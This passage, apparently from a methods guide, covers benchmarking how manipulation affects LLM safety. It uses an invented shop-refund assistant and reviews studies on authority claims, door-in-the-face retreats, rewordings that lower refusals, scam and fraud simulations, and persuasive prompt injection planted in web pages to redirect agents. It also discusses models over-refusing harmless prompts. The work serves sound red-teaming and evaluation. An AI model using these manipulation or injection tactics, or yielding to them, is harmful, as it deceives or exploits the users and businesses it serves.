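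### Related and unrelated refusals

In a retreat, the model refuses a request and the user then asks for less. The unrelated-refusal arm separates these two events. Jordan reports cold and retreat rates specific to this comparison, which are within about two points of the main rates. Opus 5 complied 27.2% of the time when asked cold, 44.0% after refusing an unrelated request, and 65.5% after refusing a larger version of the same request. Of the 38.3-point gain, 16.8 points came with a refusal of any kind, and the other 21.5 depended on the refused request being related.

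Haiku 4.5 complied 30.8% of the time when asked cold, 12.7% after refusing a larger related request, and 0.3% after refusing an unrelated one. The total, which compares only the first two conditions, can mislead because it suggests that retreating from a larger request makes Haiku less compliant. Adding the unrelated-refusal condition shows that an earlier refusal makes Haiku far less compliant and that a related retreat recovers about 12 points of the loss.

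The related refusal did better than the unrelated one on all nine models, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, and the difference was significant on seven. Both arms used the same 60 larger requests equally often, and models refused them at rates that differed by at most 1.7 points between arms, so the advantage is unlikely to come from one arm having harder opening requests.

As Jordan points out, the experiment still needs an arm that opens with a harmless question on an unrelated subject. The model answered the warm-up, which was related to the final request, and refused the opening request that was unrelated. When compliance fell after that refusal, the cause may have been the refusal or the change of subject, and the new arm would separate the two.

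### When the effect does not carry over

Good controls establish what caused an effect in one set of requests, but they don't guarantee that the effect will appear in another set. Jordan ran the same four arms on requests from ten public benchmarks that six of the models had sometimes refused. No model showed a significant gain from the retreat. The largest estimated gain was 4.0 points, on GPT-5 mini. Opus 5 had gained 36.5 points on the original requests but lost 13.3 on these.

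The loss on Opus 5 is uncertain. It comes from 30 requests with one conversation per arm, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of 33.3 points to a gain of 6.7 points. A small gain on these requests is still possible, but the data rule out a gain near 36.5 points.

Jordan attributes the difference to what the requests ask for. Most of the benchmark refusals concerned something usable, such as instructions or code, while the 60 constructed requests asked only for an opinion. In a separate test, 265 requests for usable content were rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and models then answered 263 of them every time. This is strong evidence that the kind of content affects whether a model refuses. There is weaker evidence that it also determines whether a retreat works, because that comparison was observational and used one reply per arm. In the shop, the assistant may therefore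 change its opinion of a product in response to a cue without changing the refunds it gives.

### Checking that the manipulation happened

The name "earlier refusal" is misleading for an arm in which the model often agreed to the first request. A manipulation check tests whether the intended treatment, here the refusal, took place. Jordan had the judges that scored the final reply score the first one too. They classed it as a refusal or only partial help in at least 82.3% of the retreat conversations on every model. Counting partial help is generous, though, and Opus 5 clearly refused the larger first request in only 57.5% of its conversations. In the 15 that Jordan read by hand, it fully refused in seven and gave the entire ranking in four.

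Dropping the conversations in which the manipulation failed can change the measured gain. Opus 5 granted the small request 42.3% of the time when its first reply was a clear refusal, and at least 97% of the time after any other first reply. Keeping only the clear refusals and subtracting the overall cold rate of 29.3% would reduce the gain from 36.5 points to 13.0.

That subtraction compares different sets of requests. Opus 5 was more likely to refuse the larger version of requests it was also reluctant to answer cold, so those requests are overrepresented in the remaining conversations. When Jordan compared the remaining conversations with cold rates for the same requests, the gain was 27.0 points with every conversation weighted equally and 33.7 with every request weighted equally. Which conversations are dropped and how the rest are weighted can therefore change the estimate considerably.

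A hypothetical example from the shop shows how dropping cases can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose the testers first ask the assistant to accept a return one day late and then make the main request. On the 20 easier requests, it accepts the late return 80% of the time and grants the main request 40% of the time, whether or not the earlier turn is included. On the 20 harder requests, the figures are 20% and 10%. Within each group, whether the assistant accepts the late return is unrelated to whether it grants the main request.

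With 200 conversations in each group, both arms have 80 + 20 = 100 successes out of 400, or 25%, so the cue effect is zero. The testers then drop the conversations in which the assistant refused the late return. They keep 160 easier and 40 harder conversations, with 64 + 4 = 68 successes out of 200, or 34%. The control arm has no late return, so they drop nothing from it and report a cue effect of 34 − 25 = 9 points.

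The main analysis should therefore keep every conversation in its assigned arm, whether or not the manipulation worked. This intention-to-treat analysis estimates what happens when an attacker tries the whole sequence, including when the first step fails. The testers should publish how often the manipulation succeeded and can add the filtered estimate as a secondary result. Jordan follows this approach.

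If the manipulation often fails, a better remedy is to change the design. The testers can write the assistant's first reply themselves and insert the same agreement or refusal into every conversation in the arm. This ensures that the treatment takes place, but the assistant may respond differently to words it would not have produced.

A supervisor claim in a single message needs a different check, since the claim is always present. Two people who don't know which arm a message belongs to can confirm that they see the claim in the attack and not in the control. After the assistant replies, the testers can also ask it, in a copy of the conversation, who it thinks it is talking to. Asking earlier would draw attention to the claim. They should keep conversations in which the assistant disbelieves the customer, because disbelief is one way it resists the attack, and excluding those conversations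 would inflate the attack success rate.

### Arms for the support assistant

The table lists nine arms for the shop. Every arm ends with the same refund request, and the order record contains no manager's exception. A team that tests only the supervisor claim in a single message needs the first three arms. The other six are for attacks that use an earlier agreement or a retreat. At 400 conversations per arm, the full set takes 3,600 conversations.

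| Arm | What the assistant receives | Compare with | What the difference would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold control | The refund request alone | None | The cold rate itself shows how often simply asking succeeds |
| Matched control | The request and a statement that the headphones were a gift | Cold control | What the added statement does without a trust cue |
| Supervisor claim | The request and the claim | Matched control | The cue effect of the claim |
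| | | Cold control | What an attacker gains over simply asking |
| Related harmless turn | A question about return postage, its answer, then the request | Cold control | What an ordinary exchange about returns does |
| Unrelated harmless turn | A question about a kettle's capacity, its answer, then the request | Related harmless turn | Whether the subject of the earlier exchange matters |
| Small agreement | The assistant accepts another return one day late, then gets the request | Related harmless turn | What the earlier concession adds to an ordinary exchange |
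| Agreement cited | The same concession, which the customer then gives as a reason | Small agreement | What the appeal to consistency adds |
| Unrelated refusal | The assistant declines to reveal a supplier's prices, then gets the request | Unrelated harmless turn | What an earlier refusal does when the subject is unrelated in both arms |
| Retreat | The assistant declines a refund with extra compensation, then gets the request for the refund alone | Unrelated refusal | What it adds that the refused request was a larger version of this one |
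| | | Cold control | What an attacker gains from the whole sequence |

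## Choosing requests and varying the wording

To write the prompts for each arm of the shop's benchmark, someone has to decide how the customer says she is a supervisor, what the matched control says instead, and which 40 requests follow. These choices can change the success rate more than the cue does.

Compliance with the Wharton controls varied widely with their wording, even though none was meant to persuade. The controls made the same six requests to the same three models, yet average compliance ranged from 19% in the liking control to 57% in the social proof control. That 38-point range is more than twice the average cue effect of 16 percentage points. Each average comes from 9,000 conversations, so chance alone would move it by only about a point.

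The controls differ in more than phrasing. One describes a scene with a stranger, another is a data request addressed to software, and the commitment control is the request alone. The 38 points therefore combine the effects of framing, format and wording, but a tester writing "a message without the cue" could vary all three.

Researchers have the same freedom in choosing the cue. The 10-point authority effect came from naming an eminent person, so we can't infer from it what effect a job title, a staff number or a letter in an official tone would have. Meincke and colleagues warn that effects varied substantially with how they worded each principle, and that their results are not a general ranking of the principles. Jordan makes a similar point about the door-in-the-face technique, which ranks near the bottom in studies that reduce it to a single message without a real refusal.

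### How far rewording moves refusals

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests to five older models in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect question. The average rate of harmful replies across the models varied little, from about 12% for the original wording to between 8% and 13% for the other forms. But depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe reply in the original wording and a harmful one in at least one other form. Chance variation between replies doesn't explain this, because sending the original wording five times to two of the models, at temperature 0, never turned a safe result into a harmful one.

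Zhou and colleagues conclude that testing a single wording makes models look safer than they are, which is true if the attacker can try all five forms. For an attacker who sends one message, the original wording did not understate the risk, since it drew more harmful replies on average than three of the four alternatives. A benchmark of trust cues needs identically worded requests in every arm, because otherwise some requests will change from failure to success for reasons unrelated to the cue.

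Changing a single word can affect whether a model refuses a request. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless requests that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across eight small open models. The researchers used measurements of a model's internal activity to find the most sensitive word, so an arbitrary synonym swap would probably have much less effect. Replacing a word that the search had marked as inert changed refusals by at most 2 points.

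Zhang and colleagues picked 24 words that they expected to reassure a model, including words about authorisation and professional work, but no group of these words lowered refusals. Words for literary styles, found by an automatic scan of the vocabulary, did lower refusals. The word rankings also differed between models, so testers can't remove the sensitive words once and assume the text is neutral for every target.

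Most evidence on prompt format concerns accuracy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites accuracy differences of up to 76 points on Llama-2-13B from small changes in prompt layout, but treats a similar effect on safety scores as untested. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), several older open models refused more often to judge whether a text was offensive when the prompt didn't force them to choose an answer. Refusals hardly varied between prompts on a logical inference task.

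Sometimes wording matters very little. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that four versions of a prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% on a multiple-choice test. In a safety test that varied the wording of the judge's instructions but not the requests, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score. But judge wording can have a larger effect. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that different judge prompts moved one model's harmful rate from 13.3% to 37.5%. None of these studies varied the wording of a trust cue, so a new benchmark has to measure that effect.

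### Wordings as a sample

Psychologists have long dealt with the same problem in experiments on language. In 1973, Clark described the mistake of analysing particular words or sentences as if they were the only ones of interest, which *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) calls the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Suppose an experimenter compares how quickly people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs. Testing more people gives a better estimate of the difference for those 40 words, but it doesn't show whether the difference holds for other nouns and verbs. To generalise, the experimenter has to treat the words as a sample too.

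Messing applies this reasoning to language models by treating both test items and prompt wordings as random draws. Reduced to the parts that matter for the shop and applied to the cue effect, Messing's formula for the uncertainty of an average becomes

Var(Δ̂) = σ²_w/V + σ²_r/N + σ²_wr/(NV) + σ²_e/(NVR),

where V is the number of wordings, N the number of requests and R the number of replies to each message. The cue effect varies between wordings by σ²_w and between requests by σ²_r. The term σ²_wr covers wordings that work better with some requests than with others, and σ²_e is chance variation between replies.

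More replies reduce only the last term, and more requests do not change the first. A study with one wording therefore keeps all of σ²_w however many conversations it runs, and it cannot estimate σ²_w.

### From a specification to a set of wordings

The first step is to write a specification of the cue. For the shop, it might require the customer to state, in 12 to 25 words, that she is a supervisor at this shop before she makes her request. She must not mention urgency, threaten to complain, flatter the assistant or claim that the policy allows the refund. Sentence structure, formality and the exact job title can vary.

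*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes levels of rewriting that testers can use to limit how far a request can be rewritten. The strictest level keeps every entity, event and action and changes only the words, while looser levels drop one or more of these. A strict specification supports conclusions about one claim, such as being a supervisor at this shop. To draw conclusions about authority in general, testers have to include other ranks and institutions, and the effects will probably vary more.

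Several people should then write wordings independently, because one writer's versions tend to share habits. Automatic tools can have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues made three of their four rewordings with the same Chinese translation tools, which they acknowledge may explain part of the similarity between the results. Their paraphrasing method is still worth using. They translated each request into a distant language and back, then discarded results that were nearly identical to the original or so different that the meaning might have changed.

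Each wording needs its own matched control, with the substitute statement placed where the claim appears in the attack. The blinded readers who check that only the attack contains the claim should also rate how polite, urgent, clear and sympathetic each message is. The testers should decide beforehand how large a gap between the attack and control ratings they will accept, since a few raters could easily miss a real difference.

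In Zhou and colleagues' check, the judge model found that 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions kept the original intent, but only 82.4% of the indirect questions did. Some of the indirect questions had become milder requests, which would lower the rate of harmful responses regardless of how the tested model responds to indirect phrasing. The same model rated both intent and harm, so one misreading could affect both scores, a problem that separate raters would avoid.

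Testers can reject a wording for its ratings, but not for failing to persuade the model. If they drafted 20 wordings and kept the five that worked best, they would be estimating the strength of the best wordings, and the result would tend to rise with the number of wordings they tried. For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues treat the success rate of the best attack in a set as a separate estimand.

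Every wording should appear with every request. If one wording appeared only with voucher requests and another only with refund requests, the testers couldn't separate the effect of the wording from the difficulty of the request.

### What five wordings show

In this invented example, the shop's testers follow this procedure and write five new wordings of the supervisor claim. They pair each wording with all 40 requests and collect five replies to each message. This makes 200 conversations per wording in each arm, or 2,000 across both arms.

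| Wording | With the claim | Matched control | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 20% | +4 |
| 2 | 27% | 17% | +10 |
| 3 | 30% | 18% | +12 |
| 4 | 35% | 17% | +18 |
| 5 | 42% | 16% | +26 |

Two studies using the same assistant, requests and judge could have reached different conclusions because they used different wordings. Researchers who tested only wording 1 would have reported an effect of 4 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 12 if they treated the replies as independent. They might have concluded that the assistant resists supervisor claims. Researchers who tested only wording 5 would have reported 26 points, with an interval from about 17 to 35 under the same assumption, and warned the shop about a serious weakness.

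The mean of the five effects is 14 points. Their deviations from it are −10, −4, −2, 4 and 12, so the standard deviation is

s = √((100 + 16 + 4 + 16 + 144) / 4) = √70 ≈ 8.4 points.

If the testers treat the five wordings as the sample, the standard error is 8.4/√5 ≈ 3.7. For five observations, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean, which gives 14 ± 10.4, or about 4 to 24 points. If they instead pooled the 1,000 conversations in each arm and ignored the wordings, they would get an interval of about 10 to 18 points. That narrower interval applies only to these five wordings, because it leaves out the uncertainty about how well another supervisor claim would work.

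With 200 conversations per arm, random variation between replies would account for about 18 of the variance of 70, leaving about 52 for real differences between wordings. Even an unlimited number of replies to the same wordings would therefore narrow the interval only from ±10.4 to about ±9 points. Ten wordings with half as many replies each would require the same total number of replies as the original design and, if the real differences stayed as large, would narrow the interval to about ±6.7 points.

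The interval is still rough. It assumes that the five wordings are random draws from everything the specification allows and that their effects roughly follow a normal distribution, which five values are too few to confirm. It also treats the 40 requests as fixed. A crossed random-effects model can treat both wordings and requests as samples, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives sample code for one.

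The testers should publish all five effects alongside the mean, the standard deviation and the interval. If the ranking of two assistants changes with the wording, they should say so, as *EvalSafetyGap* recommends, instead of reporting only the average ranking.

### Requests with room to move

A cue can't raise the success rate of a request that the assistant already grants every time. In Jordan's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol granted 26 of the 60 requests every time when asked cold. Opus 4.8 complied only 3.7% of the time when asked cold, which left almost no room to measure a decrease. On one of the two models with the lowest cold rates, the harmless warm-up changed the results for only four requests. The exact test Jordan used can't give a p-value below 0.125 with only four changes, even if they are all in the same direction.

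Meincke and colleagues avoided these limits by using only requests that the models sometimes answered and sometimes refused. They grouped regulated substances by pharmacological type, tested every candidate without persuasion, and drew one of each type from those that met this criterion. This makes a cue effect easier to detect, but the result then describes only requests of this kind.

The middle band can be a small part of that population. Jordan ran 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks through six models. The models refused at most 2.8% of the requests in XSTest, a set of safe requests that look unsafe, and 60% to 98% of those in the harmful sets. Outside the harmful sets, only 1.9% to 15.0% of the requests that a model had refused got mixed answers when Jordan repeated them. If the shop's testers use only borderline requests, a cue effect of 14 points on those requests could be close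 to zero across all customer requests. The testers should report what share of the candidates fell in the band and, if possible, run a random sample of unselected requests as a separate set.

Writing new borderline requests is difficult too. When Jordan gave a model a written description of the kind of request needed, 10% of its suggestions were usable. Showing it examples of requests that Opus 5 had refused and others it had answered raised the yield to 70%, but the yield fell to 22.8% when each new request had to cover a different combination of subject and criticism. Testers who choose the method with the highest yield may end up with 40 versions of the same request.

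Using a variety of requests is worth the extra work because the cue effect differs so much between them. Jordan estimated that, for Opus 5, going from 10 requests to 60, with ten replies to each, would narrow the 95% interval from ±19.4 to ±8.7 points.

### Selecting on refusals

Jordan kept a constructed request only if Opus 5 had refused it at least once in four cold attempts. Jordan didn't use the other models to select requests, and their cold compliance on the final set ranged from 3.7% to 58.8%. These rates don't show which models are more cautious in general, because the requests are all near the limit of what Opus 5 will answer.

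This problem affects differences between cue effects less, though the models still start at different distances from the floor and ceiling. Jordan could show that the starting point didn't explain the main contrast, because Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar cold rates but responded to the retreat in opposite directions.

Choosing separate requests for each model makes the results harder to compare, because the models no longer answer the same questions. When Jordan did this with the public benchmarks, the number of requests per model ranged from 9 to 144. To compare several assistants, the shop's testers could screen the candidate requests on a panel of models, select by the panel's average, and give every assistant the same final set.

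Selecting requests by their past replies also produces regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more typical ones. This is why compliance on Jordan's benchmark requests was lower in the new cold arm than in the screening round. In an invented example from the shop, the assistant has a 5% chance of granting each of 80 candidate requests and a 50% chance of granting each of another 20. The testers draw four replies to each request and keep those that get at least one grant and one refusal.

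About 15 of the 80 difficult requests pass the screening because the assistant happens to grant them once, and 17 or 18 of the other requests also pass. The assistant granted the selected requests about 39% of the time during screening, but its true rate on them is about 29%.

Running the cold arm again solves this, provided nobody uses the new replies to select requests again. Jordan tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol's loss from the retreat remained after removing the 26 requests at the ceiling, and found a loss of 13.5 points on the other 34 (p = 0.014). But the same cold replies had both identified the ceiling and supplied the baseline, so Jordan repeated the analysis with half of the cold replies for each purpose. The loss was then 12.1 points and no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.064).

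### Requests that break no rule

Screening for borderline requests doesn't establish that granting them would be wrong. The 160-prompt set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined was supposed to contain ten violations for each of 16 categories of forbidden use. With no attack, the tested models complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts, and in categories such as adult content the rate reached 80% to 94%.

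The prompts suggest that those rates don't mean the models were very unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying with many of them would not violate any reasonable reading of the providers' policies. Examples from the adult content category include requests for tips on using dating apps and for explanations of how paid subscriptions work. The researchers rated only the ten political prompts individually, so the exact share of invalid prompts in the whole set is unknown.

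Harmless prompts distort the measured effect of a cue in two ways. If a model already answers 94% of them, a cue can raise the answer rate by at most 6 percentage points. If a model sometimes refuses a harmless prompt, that prompt may pass a screen meant to select requests the model answers only some of the time. When a cue then gets the prompt answered, it has corrected an over-refusal, but the benchmark counts a successful attack.

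The shop's testers should therefore check the requests against the policy before screening them. For each request, two people who know the policy write down which reply would break it and which clause that reply would violate. If they can't agree, they drop or rewrite the request. This would also expose missing details, such as the purchase date in a refund request. Some of the political prompts didn't specify that the campaign was political, and Llama 3 treated one as being about marketing.

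A benchmark should include the policy text along with the requests, because policies change. OpenAI has revised its usage policy several times, and Chouldechova and colleagues had to work out which version was probably in force when the 160 prompts were first used.

### Languages other than English

Translating requests can raise or lower the rate of harmful replies. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, translation into Chinese raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 7.6% to 13.5% and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 14.9% to 7.8%. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often in Chinese (58.6% of the time) than in English (71.4%), because more of its Chinese replies were neither refusals nor useful harmful content. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would therefore have made the model look less safe in Chinese.

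Trust cues are also hard to translate. A literal translation of "shift supervisor" may suggest a different rank. French and German speakers have to choose between a formal and a familiar word for "you", and the familiar one could signal rapport. If the attack and its control use different forms, comparing them no longer isolates the effect of the claim.

The shop's testers can keep one specification and have native speakers write the messages and controls in each language, as Chouldechova and colleagues suggest for English and French in Canada. Raters who speak the language then repeat the blind check, and the testers measure each cue's effect against a control in the same language.

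The benchmark needs several wordings in every language. If the testers used only wording 5 in English and a French equivalent of wording 1, they might find a 22-point gap between the languages that came entirely from the choice of wording.

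## Running conversations and agent tasks so that they can be repeated

A tester can easily repeat a single message to the shop's assistant, but rapport and earlier agreements take several turns to establish, and each reply changes what a real customer would say next. If a customer opens with a remark about her garden, the assistant may chat about tomatoes in one run and ask for her order number in another. Testers have to decide how much of this variation to allow.

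*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) gives one reason to expect more variation in longer conversations. The study split instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces and revealed at most one piece per turn. The average score of 15 models fell from 90% to 65%. Their best runs became only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs grew considerably. These were ordinary tasks, so the result may not carry over to attacks.

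As a control, they also put all the pieces into one message, which kept the rewording but removed the separate turns. The shop's testers can use the same control by putting the gardening chat and the refund request into a single message, to see whether spreading them over a conversation makes any difference.

### A fixed script with prewritten replies

In the most repeatable design, the testers write both sides of the conversation in advance, including the assistant's friendly replies about gardening. The target model writes only the answer to the refund request. Every target receives the same history, and a second team can send exactly the same input. Buyl and colleagues used this design for their prewritten dialogues.

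The script presents prewritten friendly replies as the assistant's own, so this design doesn't test whether rapport would develop. An assistant that always steers customers back to their orders, for example, would never have written those replies. The result therefore estimates the effect of rapport once it exists, and an attacker who still has to build it may be less successful.

If a script doesn't suit the target model, the mismatch can show in the final answer, for example when the model corrects or disowns something in its scripted replies. Testers can also check beforehand by sending the opening messages live and counting how often the model's own replies resemble the scripted ones. If the model declines to chat in most runs, the scripted conversation rarely happens with that model.

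### Fixed user turns with live replies

In the second design, the testers write only the customer's messages and the target answers each one. Jordan's door-in-the-face experiment used this design. Another team can resend the same messages but will get different replies.

A scripted customer can't respond to what the assistant says. If the assistant asks for her order number, her next message may thank it for a gardening tip it never gave. She then seems careless or automated, which could make the attack less effective. Targets that ask more questions will receive more messages that don't fit. A reader should therefore mark whether each customer message fits the conversation, and the testers should report the share that don't fit for each target.

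*Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed messages and a simple branching rule to test whether a model recognises fraud aimed at it or its user. The researchers collected 146 real cases, extracted the strategies behind them, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 write new fraudulent messages. Filtering left 2,141 base messages in English and Chinese. Each has three prewritten follow-ups, which add credibility, then urgency, then emotional appeal, for a total of 8,564 texts.

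GPT-4o-mini judges whether the target has identified the fraud, fallen for it or asked for more details. Only a request for details triggers the next message. A target still asking after four rounds counts as a failure.

Across 15 models, the overall defence rate ranged from 38.92% for GLM-3-turbo to 92.55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. How the task was framed mattered even more in some categories. GPT-4o resisted 76.67% of fake job postings when advising as a helpful assistant, but only 1.33% when told to play the person receiving them. A team repeating the test with a different system prompt could get a very different result from the same messages.

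The follow-up messages were written before any target model had asked a question, so they may not answer what it asks. For example, a model that asks for an employer's registration number may get more background on the job, and then a deadline. The judge also affects the conversation, because a judging error can end it early or cause a message to be sent that should not have been. Replacing the judge would therefore require new conversations as well as new scores.

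The design can't show which follow-up works best, because the follow-ups always come in the same order and the later ones go only to targets that keep replying with requests for details. It also can't measure over-refusal, because every case is fraudulent.

Yang and colleagues have published their code, so a second team can repeat the procedure with the same fixed texts. The team should first check how the code ends conversations and scores defences, because the paper describes conversations that stop once the target identifies the fraud, but defines a successful defence as identifying it "in all four conversation rounds".

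### A live attacker model

In the third design, another model plays the customer and writes each message after reading the assistant's reply. It can answer questions and change its approach, so its messages usually fit the conversation. The testers keep its instructions and settings constant, but its wording can vary between runs. A second team can repeat the procedure and compare the rates, but it shouldn't expect the same conversations.

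This flexibility adds a second model whose behaviour can change the result. The table lists what the shop's testers would hold constant or record about that model.

| Setting | How it can change the result | The shop's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An update can make the attacker stronger or weaker | Use one snapshot, and record its name, temperature and run dates |
| Instructions | Knowledge of the policy can help the attacker choose its claims | Publish the full prompt, which leaves out the policy |
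| Stopping rule | An attacker that gives up early makes the target look safer | Stop when the system issues a refund or the turn limit is reached |
| Turn limit | More turns give more chances to succeed | Allow ten customer messages |
| Access to the judge | An attacker that sees verdicts can adjust until it succeeds | Show it no verdicts |
| Attacker refusals | They can pass for resistance by the target | Label them separately and keep the transcripts |

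In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight live models play scammers and victims in ten fictional kinds of fraud. They ran 18,648 conversations in English and Chinese, each at most ten turns long. In English, the scam succeeded in 5.4% of conversations, the victim detected it in 32.6%, and 41.3% ended without a result. The remaining 21% or so broke down through repetition, refusal or incoherence. The Chinese figures, in the same order, were 4.1%, 37.9%, 29.6% and about 28%.

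The turn limit may have affected these figures. Conversations without a result lasted more than nine turns on average, so many probably ended because they reached the limit. With more turns, some might have ended in a successful scam and others in detection.

The scammer model also reported the outcome when it ended a conversation. Two trained annotators checked every label against the transcript and corrected mistakes. But if the scammer stopped too soon, they couldn't determine what would have happened had the conversation continued.

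Yuan and colleagues don't plan to release the full conversations for now, because others could use them to train malicious models. They have published sample prompts, summary statistics and their categories of tactics. A second team could build a similar simulation from these, but it couldn't check the original labels or replay the original attacks.

*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) tests an assistant that plans a trip, a house purchase or insurance for its user. The assistant negotiates with an external agent, which represents a service provider and attacks the assistant while helping with the plan. The benchmark has 864 attacks across 12 user profiles: 611 are attempts to obtain private information, and 253 are attempts to cause unwanted actions, such as cancelling an insurance policy or choosing a more expensive option.

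The external agent often built trust without a script. In one conversation, it recommended places for climbing and diving, then asked for the user's medical insurance number and called the request "standard protocol". In the seven attacks the researchers examined in detail, such requests usually came on the second or third turn. Since the agent chose its own wording and timing, different targets faced different combinations of rapport and claimed authority.

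All seven models were tested on the travel tasks. Success rates for privacy attacks ranged from 27.6% against Gemini 2.5 Flash to 88.5% against GPT-5. For security attacks, which seek unwanted actions, they ranged from 2.2% against Claude Haiku 3.5 to 55.3% against GPT-5. In the security tests, Haiku completed only 64% of the required parts of its plans, compared with 95% for GPT-5, so some attacks on Haiku may have failed because the plan never got far enough.

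Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. But they list one "agents model" for each result and name no separate model for the external agent. If the same model played both sides, the more capable assistants also faced more capable attackers, so the results can't separate the effect of the assistant's capability from the effect of the attacker's.

Their stopping rules can also affect the results. They told the external agent to abandon an attack after a few turns of resistance, so the rates are weak evidence of how a more persistent attacker would do. Conversations that exceed a time limit restart, up to a set number of times. If long arguments with a resistant assistant are more likely to time out, restarting them would remove some of the resistance from the results. A benchmark with this rule should report the number of restarts for each target.

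The researchers have released their code, data, logs and interaction protocols, so another team can recompute the published rates from the saved conversations or rerun the attacks.

### Telling a weak attacker from a resistant target

A low success rate can mean that the target is hard to manipulate or that the attacker is bad at manipulating it. In the English conversations run by Yuan and colleagues, the success rate ranged from 0.8% with DeepSeek-R1 as the victim to 16.5% with Qwen-Max. Across scammers, it ranged from 0.4% for Qwen-Max to 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who used only Qwen-Max as the scammer would have found almost no successful scams and might have concluded that all eight victims were safe.

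Refusals by the attacker have the same effect. When Grok-4 played the scammer in Chinese, 51.1% of its conversations broke down and 3.7% succeeded, or 7.6% of those that did not break down. The study understates how common this problem is because the researchers had excluded models whose safety training kept interrupting the role-play.

Testers need to record which side ended a conversation that broke down, because the victim can cause breakdowns as well as the attacker. Yuan and colleagues linked 87% of the victims' errors in Chinese to safety refusals. In a benchmark of victim models, dropping every breakdown would discard cases where the victim defended itself by refusing to continue, along with those where the attacker refused and the victim was never tested.

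When an attack succeeds less often against one assistant, replaying saved openings helps to show whether that assistant resists better or the attacker refuses to continue more often. In an invented example, a live attacker obtains refunds in 60 of 200 conversations with assistant A (30%) and 24 of 200 with assistant B (12%). The testers find in the logs that the attacker refused to continue in 10 conversations with A and 110 with B. They take the remaining 190 and 90 conversations, cut each one just before the assistant's answer to the final refund request, and have both assistants answer that request in all 280.

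| Openings recorded with | A grants the refund | B grants the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A (190) | 32% | 29% |
| Assistant B (90) | 28% | 27% |

The assistants now differ by only 1 to 3 points, so most of the original 18-point gap came from the attacker's refusals. The testers include openings from both assistants because each opening contains one assistant's replies. If they used only A's conversations, B would have to continue from replies it didn't write, as it does with a fixed script.

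Replay can also hide a real strength. B's early requests for proof may have caused the attacker to refuse, which would protect the shop against similar attackers. Only the live rate includes this protection, so the testers should report both the live and replay rates. They can also run the attacker against a deliberately lax assistant. If the attacker can't get refunds there either, its failures against other assistants are weak evidence that those assistants are safe.

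### Human attackers

People can improvise, notice hesitation and try approaches that a model would refuse to use. Laban and Hayashi consider real users the most natural source of conversations but note that they are harder to scale and reproduce. In an attack study, the testers can hold the briefing, time limit, payment and target constant, but they can't have the same person make the same attempt twice, because she remembers the first one.

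The test is still not fully realistic, because participants know they are in a test and a volunteer seeking an imaginary refund has less to gain than a fraudster. Volunteers may also get tired, reuse an approach that worked earlier, or give up, which shows up in the transcripts as shorter attempts, repeated wording and success rates that change during a session. If everyone attacks assistant A first and assistant B second, practice will make B look weaker, so the testers should assign the order at random.

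Each participant should have an anonymous code in the data, so that others can see whether one skilled attacker produced most of the successes. If the participants consent, the testers can publish the transcripts. A second team could then replay the opening of each conversation exactly, but would need new people to repeat the live study.

### Agent environments that reset

An agent's actions can change the conditions for the next run. If the shop's assistant refunds the headphones, the next run begins with an order that has already been refunded. The testers should restore the same copy of the order database before every run and check that the restoration worked. They also have to keep the date the assistant sees the same in every run. Otherwise, an order that is 28 days old on Monday will be over the 30-day limit by Thursday, and the right answer will change.

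ConVerse uses a language model to simulate the user's files and tools, which makes new situations easy to create. But the model could return different results for the same query in two runs. An ordinary program with a saved starting state avoids that source of variation.

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their benchmark uses copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork that behave the same way each time.

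The agent receives an ordinary task, such as finding the room number of a calendar event. In the event's location field, which users can edit, the attacker has put persuasive text and a button or link. If the agent clicks it, the browser goes to an outside site and the attack counts as a success.

Each site has three tasks, for a total of 18. The researchers paired each task with each of 35 templates, producing 630 cases. The templates combine seven principles of persuasion with five ways of manipulating a model, such as listing false reasoning steps. The researchers set the temperature to 0, allowed at most 35 steps, and gave the agent each page as an accessibility tree, a text outline of its elements. This ensured that every agent received the attacker's text exactly as written.

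Each of six models ran all 630 cases once. The agents clicked in 948 of the 3,780 runs, or 25%.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

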